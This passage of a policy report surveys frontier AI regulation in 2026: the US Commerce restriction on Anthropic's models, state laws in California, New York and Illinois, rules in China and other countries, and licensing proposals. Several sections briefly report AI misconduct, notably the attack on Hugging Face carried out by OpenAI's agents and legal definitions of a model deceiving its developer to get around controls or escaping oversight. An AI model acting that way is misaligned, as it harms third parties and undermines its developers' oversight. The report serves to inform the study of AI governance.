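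Kessler confirmed in testimony in July that there had been no interagency review and said that the law didn't require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter. That is a reasonable answer for the military-intelligence power, but it is less convincing for the emerging-technology power in section 4817, because that statute requires consultation. If Commerce can't rely on section 4817, it has to justify a worldwide restriction using a power aimed at particular countries.

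Getting a court to settle these questions is hard because the Act exempts export control decisions from most of the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and software company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide. No ruling on the main legal question is publicly known.

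### Why only Anthropic?

Anthropic was already fighting the government in court over a February decision by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) to label the company a supply chain risk. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, publicly celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which, according to Just Security, led some people to suspect that the government was targeting Anthropic.

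More innocent explanations are possible. Anthropic had just released an unusually capable model, and Amazon had brought the government evidence of a weakness in that model and not in others. Without published criteria, an outsider can't tell which explanation is right. War on the Rocks makes a related criticism, that a system like this lets public outcomes depend on private companies' unverified claims. Amazon has a stake in Anthropic but also develops its own AI models.

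### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

On 26 June, the day that Lutnick partly relaxed the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. The company had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it began with a small group of "trusted partners", which *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts at around 20 organisations. OpenAI gave officials the partners' names and officials responded with feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Customers needed the government's clearance to get access.

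The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was good at finding flaws in software. In OpenAI's tests on two web browsers, it found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. That put it below OpenAI's own "Critical" level for cyber risk.

OpenAI presented its decision as voluntary and said it had agreed because this was the strongest path to a wider release within weeks. But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

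### Was this permission?

From 12 to 30 June 2026, Anthropic needed a licence to let a foreigner use either model. Because it couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, it needed a licence to offer Fable 5 to the public at all.

But this control was narrower than a nuclear site licence. Anthropic could still train new models, and its American employees could keep using the two restricted ones. The government also imposed the requirement after the release, so it worked like a stop power. Anthropic doesn't seem to have received a licence. It negotiated until Lutnick dropped the requirement, so in practice it needed one minister's agreement.

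Officials cleared customers for GPT-5.6 before its release, as they might under a licensing system, but no known statute or order required OpenAI to wait for them. OpenAI could have refused, but its cooperation was not quite voluntary, because the Commerce Department had just used a letter to take a competitor's best product off the market. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next company come forward, he said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

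Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls the result an "informal" licensing regime, without consistent rules or public transparency. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, calls it a "backdoor" one. Both object to the lack of a set procedure. A company applying to ONR for a nuclear site licence can read what it must prove, and gets written reasons if ONR refuses. Nobody has published what OpenAI's customers had to show, or how a customer could appeal if officials turned it down.

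The best defence of the government is that it may have needed to act quickly. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and if its safeguards had failed, waiting months for a new rule would have been reckless. That justifies letting the government act first, but not withholding its reasons afterwards. It could have published general criteria once the emergency had passed. Mayer Brown suggests doing this through a temporary category on the control list for items that BIS has not yet classified. A published entry there would have shown every developer which abilities concerned the government.

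### July to December 2026

In July, CNBC reported that the administration was going further. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that officials now decided which organisations could use new frontier models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The two accounts may be compatible, since officials can choose a model's first customers without formally approving its release.

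What happened with Mythos 5 partly supports this. After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have the model. The testing framework under Trump's June order was meant to make the process more predictable. In late July, however, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear which models the framework would cover and whether it was truly voluntary.

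CAISI, which tests the models, has become less open. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. If Commerce again restricts a model because of a CAISSI evaluation, the public may have even less information to judge the decision by.

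BIS issued a new rule on remote access in November, but it concerns chips. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip controls. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. BIS attached the requirement to the hardware, which can certainly be exported, and so avoided claiming that remote use is itself an export. It made no such rule for models, and the same document deleted the old entry for model weights.

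By early December 2026, no second order like the one to Anthropic had become public. Several companies voluntarily delayed their models that autumn. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also repeated his call for a legal power to halt dangerous models.

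BIS may have sent other letters, but it doesn't publish them. This one became public because Anthropic had to explain to its customers why two models were no longer available. A developer that received a similar letter before releasing a model would have no customers using that model to notify, so the public might not learn of the letter.

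## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

Congress has passed no frontier AI law, but three states have. California's has been in force since January 2026, while New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None of them lets an official refuse or halt the release of a model. New York and Illinois will forbid large developers to operate without filing a disclosure statement, but developers won't have to ask for approval when they file.

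### The stricter bill that California rejected

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Before training a model above the bill's size threshold, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Developers would have judged that risk themselves instead of applying for a license, but a developer that released a model after misjudging its risk would have broken the law. The state's attorney general could have asked a court to enforce these requirements.

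Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, based on their report. Staff at the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

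### Who California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Later training counts towards the total. Suppose Larkmoor, the imaginary London company, uses 5 × 10^25 operations on its main training run and another 6 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the model, even though neither stage alone reaches the threshold.

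Most of the duties in California's law fall on "large" frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, combined with that of companies under common control, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold very little would not have these duties, however capable its model. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions.

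### The published safety framework

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The law defines catastrophic risk much as the federal FRONTIER Act would, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

The law leaves each company to set its own limit on acceptable risk, and the state can penalise a company that doesn't follow its own framework. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework's promises vague. It is easy to tell whether a company has broken a promise to test every model's ability to help with biological weapons, but much harder if the company promised only "appropriate" testing.

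A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. As the law is worded, Larkmoor could loosen a safety limit on 1 March, release a model the next day and explain the change on 31 March.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A smaller developer need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It may leave out details to protect trade secrets or security. No official has to read the report before the release.

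### Internal use and incident reports

California's law covers internal use more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also send a summary of any assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential. A model the company never releases doesn't need a transparency report.

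Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition covers four situations:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
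- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not have had to be reported. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth situation would apply only if the agents deceived OpenAI and this increased the risk of a catastrophe. A law that requires a report only after an injury, a catastrophe or a particular kind of deception will leave out many near misses that a regulator could learn from.

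### Whistleblowers and penalties

A frontier developer in California can't punish or silence an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

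These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees something alarming would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the reporting and framework rules, up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum fine of 3%. The lawsuit may matter more than the penalty, because it could reveal to the public that a company didn't do what it promised.

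### Independent verification is voluntary in California

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, both on independent checks of AI. SB 813, written by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates what his office describes as a "voluntary flexible framework" for independent verification organisations, which will assess AI models and systems. The state must certify these organisations by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article that McNerney's office reposted. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, CIO Dive reported.

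A developer can release a model without using either scheme. But if a future law makes verification compulsory, the two laws would already give the state a way to decide who is qualified to do it.

Investigators may find it hard to be independent of AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack using a model from the same family as the models that carried it out. According to the article that McNerney's office reposted, OpenAI gave METR the computing credits used in the investigation, worth about $400,000. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but an investigator that depends on a company's models and free credits is in a weaker position than one with its own budget.

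### New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally much closer to SB 1047. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The bill would also have required an annual independent audit.

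Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original and contains neither the ban nor the audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

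A developer could therefore release a new model without breaking the RAISE Act even if it concluded that the model might help someone kill thousands of people, as long as its own framework allowed the release and it published a summary of its assessment. The developer might still face lawsuits or prosecution under other laws.

The remaining duties closely follow California's, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, published frameworks, transparency reports and quarterly summaries on internal use. New York has a stricter deadline for incidents, requiring developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. However, its definition of an incident is as narrow as California's. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees must rely on other laws for protection.

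### Can an unregistered developer operate in New York?

From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model wholly or partly in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the scheme's running costs. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model changes.

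New York opened its registration portal in November 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* both give 1 January 2027 as the deadline, though some earlier reports gave November.

Operating without registration will be unlawful, but registration is much weaker than a licence. The statement doesn't have to show that a model is safe, and the Act gives officials no power to reject a company because its model is dangerous. Larkmoor could file the statement, pay the charge and keep operating.

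After a hearing, the state can penalize a company that doesn't file $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The attorney general might also seek up to $1 million for failing to submit a required document, or use her general power to ask a court to stop persistent illegality in business. No court has considered whether she could use that power to take an unregistered model offline, and a state spokesperson declined to tell The Paypers how enforcement would work.

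A new office in the Department of Financial Services, DIGIT, will run the scheme. It can write rules that require more reporting, but it can't halt a model. Hochul is considering stronger measures, including an emergency "kill switch" for an out-of-control model, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

### Illinois adds an annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law combines California's whistleblower protections with New York's 72-hour deadline and a similar registration rule. Large developers will have to renew their disclosure statements every year.

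Illinois's main addition is an annual audit. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies.

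The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, which it must also send to the state.

Suppose Larkmoor promises in its framework to test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons, then skips the test to meet a launch date. The auditor should find this, and the attorney general could then sue. But if Larkmoor had promised only a brief test with a lenient pass mark, and carried it out, the auditor could find full compliance even if the model was dangerous. The audit also happens only once a year, so it may come months after a release. Even after a damning report, Larkmoor wouldn't have to withdraw the model.

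The penalties in the bill that the Illinois General Assembly passed match New York's, including $1,000 a day for failing to register. Skipping the audit could cost a company up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
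| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk |
| Internal use | Quarterly risk summaries | Quarterly risk summaries | Quarterly risk summaries |
| Independent audit | Voluntary verification under SB 813 | No | Every year |
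| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for main breaches | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Can an official refuse or halt a release under the Act? | No | No | No |

### Can the federal government override these laws?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. A president can't do this alone, because presidential power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. The Supreme Court applied that rule when it struck down Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

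President Trump has instead tried to pressure the states. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The order set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them, and told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants.

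The order didn't repeal any state law, and each of its threats has legal difficulties. A state could object that only Congress can attach new conditions to money it has already granted. The government would struggle to show that a state law conflicts with federal frontier AI law, because there is hardly any. The government could also argue that a state is interfering with trade between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were outside California. The free speech argument may be stronger, since these laws force companies to publish their views on risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social networks to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation.

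The threats didn't stop New York from finalising its law three months later, or Illinois from passing one in July.

Congress could settle the matter. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft would have done so by freezing state rules for AI development for three years. If the freeze had covered existing laws and run from January 2027 through December 2029, Illinois's first two annual audits might not have taken place.

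California, New York and Illinois have copied most of their definitions and duties from one another, so a developer could satisfy nearly all of the requirements by using a single framework and the shortest deadline everywhere. Supporters of preemption say that a company shouldn't have to follow 50 different rules for one model, which is a reasonable concern about AI law in general but applies less to these three laws. All three also let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, once the state has accepted it as at least equivalent. Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

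The version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan was drafting in November would override only weaker state laws. For example, if Congress required incident reports within seven days, that deadline would replace California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one. If a state law were stricter about audits but more lenient about deadlines, courts would have to decide whether it was weaker, unless the bill said whether to compare whole laws or individual requirements.

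## Do China, India, South Korea or Japan require approval?

As of early December 2026, only China comes close to requiring approval. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must in practice wait until a regulator accepts its filing, though it can train the model and use it internally without filing. India told platforms in March 2024 to get permission for unreliable models but dropped the demand two weeks later. South Korea imposes ongoing duties on developers of the largest models, and Japan relies on companies to cooperate.

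### Which Chinese services have to file

China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China.

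Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Roughly, this means that the service could influence what large numbers of people think or do. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, found that it generally covers every chatbot and image generator open to the public, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses. (Bit Wise is a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.)

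The Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. If Larkmoor, the imaginary London company, opened a laboratory in Shanghai, it could train a model of any size there and let its staff use it without filing, but it would have to file before launching a public chatbot.

Many smaller companies build their products on another company's model. If the CAC has already accepted that model's filing, a company whose app calls the model directly only has to register the app with the local internet office. The app must then show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

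### What the company submits and who tests it

The company applies to its local CAC office, which forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*. Bit Wise lists the main attachments:

- a report on the company's own security assessment;
- the service agreement for users;
- the rules for the staff who label training data;
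- a list of blocked keywords; and
- a bank of test questions.

The company also gives officials test accounts to try the model before launch. If the officials don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. This account draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. The lawyers contradicted one another on some points, such as whether provincial offices run their own tests, and described a process that kept changing.

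More is public about the tests companies run themselves. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, or promoting terrorism or pornography. The other four cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

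The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of every listed risk. Testers then draw at least 300 questions that the model ought to refuse and 300 that it ought to answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. With 300 questions in each set, that means

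300 × 0.95 = 285 refusals at least, and 300 × 0.05 = 15 wrong refusals at most.

The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a model can't pass by refusing every question about China.

The standard is a recommendation, but passing it may not be enough. *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on a 2024 draft with the same pass marks for refusals, cites advice from the Chinese technology company NetEase. NetEase recommends 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%, because provincial officials often ask for more than the standard requires.

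### Does filing work as a licence?

On paper, filing looks like notification rather than a request for approval. The algorithm registry that China created in 2022 for services that recommend content, such as news feeds, let providers file up to ten working days after launch. The 2023 Measures refer to that procedure, and a separate article covers permits that other laws may require.

Scholars disagree about whether filing works like licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, writes that lawyers see many AI firms merely registering their assessments instead of obtaining a licence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

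Sheehan's reading fits what happened to Apple. Huang and Qu report in *Apple’s AI tools get china approval* that the company first submitted some of its Apple Intelligence features in early 2025 and got clearance about a year and a half later, in July 2026. (The features briefly went live for some Chinese users in March 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026).) Under a true notification rule, like the EU's duty to notify the Commission, Apple could have launched without waiting for a reply.

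Most companies probably wait less time. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that the average filing there now took two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). But the CAC publishes only the filings that succeed, so nobody outside the government knows how many companies have given up. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always change the model and try again.

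By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed China's national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its notice for September and October, puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026, plus 955 apps registered locally. The regulator cleared 133 services in those two months, more than two a day, so its review can't resemble ONR's scrutiny of a reactor.

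A provider that breaks the Measures risks a warning, an order to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspension of the service. The regulator can also have foreign services blocked. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI governance in 2025, most local penalties were for unlawful content or missing filings and registrations.

In practice, then, filing works as a licence for public chatbots. Applicants lack some of the protections that a formal licensing law usually provides, because the CAC doesn't publish the tests its own officials use and the Measures set no deadline for a decision.

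### What China changed in 2025 and 2026

Since September 2025, China has required providers to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. In October 2025, it amended its Cybersecurity Law to add an article that supports AI development and calls for ethical rules and risk monitoring.

In August 2025, China's industry ministry and other departments published draft rules on AI ethics reviews that could affect research, which the 2023 Measures do not cover. Research projects on a short list of subjects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems, would need a second review by outside experts after passing their initial ethics review. If officials read "highly autonomous" broadly, the list might cover some of the agents that frontier developers now build.

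The newest content rules concern services that imitate a person, such as AI companions. In December 2025 the CAC published a draft that would make providers warn users against excessive use and step in when someone showed signs of addiction, according to Geo News' *China drafts strict regulations for AI services that engage users emotionally* (2025). The draft also required a new security assessment when a provider launched such a feature, or when its service reached a million registered users. The CAC and four other departments issued the final rules in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The rules set safety requirements for every stage from launch to closure and bar providers from giving users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026).

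That month the CAC also announced that an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products, and the national planning agency called for faster work on a general AI law, according to the law firm Merits & Tree.

China has also proposed requiring a licence to export advanced models. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 controlled technologies, 23 of them related to AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) gives three thresholds for models: 10^26 operations of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Press accounts differ on whether a model must also have been trained on "important data", meaning information that could endanger national security or public safety if it leaked.

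China's draft export rules would control model weights and source code, but not foreigners' use of a hosted chatbot. That avoids the main legal difficulty with the US order to Anthropic. Exports involving open-source AI would get streamlined treatment such as automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). This matters because several leading Chinese developers publish their weights.

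The consultation ran until 15 November, but one part of the announcement took effect at once. Until the final list is ready, a company must register before it sells or licenses any of the 40 technologies abroad, or transfers control of them to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the list, and suggests the ministries want better data before they decide what to license.

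### India's two weeks of "explicit permission"

On 1 March 2024, weeks before a general election, India's IT ministry sent an advisory to online platforms. It told them to get the government's "explicit permission" before making under-tested or unreliable AI models available to Indian users, to label those models as fallible, and to report on their compliance within 15 days. A week earlier, Google's Gemini chatbot had told a user that some experts described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister, had accused Google of breaking Indian law.

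The advisory had a weak legal basis. Under the Information Technology Act 2000, platforms are generally not liable for what their users post if they follow certain rules, and the ministry presented its demand as guidance on those rules. But neither the Act nor the rules gave the ministry the power to license AI models, and an advisory couldn't create that power. Chandrasekhar acknowledged that the document was only an advisory, though he presented it as a sign of the regulation to come. A platform that ignored it might still have worried about losing its protection from lawsuits.

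Founders and investors objected immediately. The advisory didn't define "under-tested" or "unreliable", and every language model is unreliable to some degree. It also didn't specify where to apply, what evidence to supply or the deadline for a reply. On 4 March Chandrasekhar said that the advisory was aimed at large platforms and didn't apply to start-ups, but the text contained no such exception.

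On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that kept the labelling requirement but dropped the requirements to get permission and submit a compliance report. The most likely reasons are the backlash from industry and the difficulty of running an approval system with no procedure and no clear legal basis. India hasn't revived the approval requirement, and government guidelines published in November 2025 concluded that the country didn't need a separate AI law at that stage.

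### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers AI generally, including rules on labelling and "high-impact" uses such as medical devices and loan decisions, but one article deals with the most powerful systems. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

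A government decree sets the threshold for these duties at 10^26 operations of training compute and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how serious its risks are. Larkmoor's model, at 1.1 × 10^26, would meet the compute condition. When the law took effect, officials said no Korean model qualified.

The developer doesn't need the ministry's approval. If it breaks the rules, the ministry can order it to stop or correct the violation. A company that skips its safety assessment can be fined only if it then ignores an order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so none is likely before late January 2027.

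The Act applies to foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users, and the largest of them must appoint a representative in Korea. The Act might not cover a model kept for internal use, because it defines an AI developer as someone who develops AI and provides it.

### Japan relies on cooperation

Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion law in May 2025, and it took full effect by September. The law set up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the headquarters to write a national plan. The law has no compute threshold, filing procedure or penalties.

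Companies that develop or use AI "must" cooperate with government policy, but the law doesn't say what happens if they refuse. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights, then give the company guidance or advice. During the scandal over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026, the government asked X to improve its safeguards. To force X to do so, it would have had to rely on other laws, such as those on privacy or obscenity.

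Japan also has an AI Safety Institute, which writes guidance on testing. Like its British counterpart, it can't make a developer submit a model.

### Testing for bad answers and testing for dangerous abilities

| | Does public release need approval? | What the authorities mainly want to prevent | Evidence they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, in practice, for most public services | Political dissent and other unlawful content | Answers to test questions, training data records, and officials' own tests |
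| India | No; the 2024 demand lasted two weeks | Misleading, biased or unlawful content, especially around elections | Labels on unreliable output |
| South Korea | No | Safety incidents involving the largest models; harm from high-impact uses | The developer's risk assessment and incident plans |
| Japan | No | Rights violations, without slowing development | Whatever companies provide when asked |

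A regulator concerned about content wants to know how often a model gives a bad answer, and it can estimate this from a sample of questions. If 3% of a chatbot's answers are unlawful, a test of 1,000 questions will show that clearly enough. The Chinese standard allows up to 10%.

The same method works badly for catastrophic risk. Suppose a model gives useful help with a biological weapon in response to one question in 10,000 of the kind that testers ask. The chance that a sample of 1,000 contains at least one such answer is

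1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095, or just under 10%.

Even if that answer turned up, the model would still pass, because one bad answer in 1,000 is far below the limit. Someone planning an attack would also keep rephrasing the same question until something worked, rather than asking questions at random. AISI's testers look for jailbreaks for this reason, but the Chinese standard's question-and-answer tests don't require anyone to attempt them.

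A Chinese technical document of February 2024, which the standard later replaced, told developers to pay attention to whether models could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. Bit Wise points out that the 2024 draft of the standard left out that passage. The final list of 31 risks doesn't mention those abilities either. The government's AI safety framework of September 2025 does discuss loss of control and weapons, but it isn't binding.

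The CAC could test for dangerous abilities without a new approval system, since it already has access to models before launch and can hold up their release, but it would need testers with different skills. Its tests would also come too late to prevent accidents like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, because a Chinese developer can run its own hacking tests on an unreleased model without filing anything.

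## What would a licence for frontier AI involve, and what are the objections?

The licences proposed in Britain and the United States would depend on whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, whereas China's filing system mainly tests whether a chatbot gives forbidden answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought the idea to wide attention in May 2023, when a US senator asked him what rules he would write. He said he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke licences. He also suggested independent audits and safety standards, including a test of whether a model can copy itself.

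More detailed proposals followed. Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for releasing frontier models and possibly for developing them. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), an article for the legal website Lawfare, Gregory Smith described separate licences for the data centre, development and deployment. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning Britain's AISI into a regulator that issues three kinds of licence.

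| Proposal | Trigger | What needs a licence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Scale of capabilities, with no figure | Any effort above that scale | A new agency |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Potential for severe, large-scale harm | Release, and possibly development | Left open |
| Smith | Frontier development, with no figure | Data centres, training and release | The Commerce or Energy department, or a new body |
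| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP for training; 10^17 FLOP a second for computing facilities | Training, large computing facilities, and products built on a licensed model | AISI, with a new board |

### When would a company need a licence?

Anderljung and colleagues thought in 2023 that licensing the models of the time might burden developers more than the risk justified. They would reserve licensing for activities that could plausibly cause large-scale harm and that other regulation can't control. The break-ins of 2026 make such harm more plausible, but it is still hard to say that milder regulation has failed, because most of it is new. The European Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026, and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

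Whether a developer needs a licence to train a model has to depend on something known before training, such as compute or the size of the company, but whether it needs one to release the model could depend on test results, as the secret threshold in President Trump's June 2026 order does.

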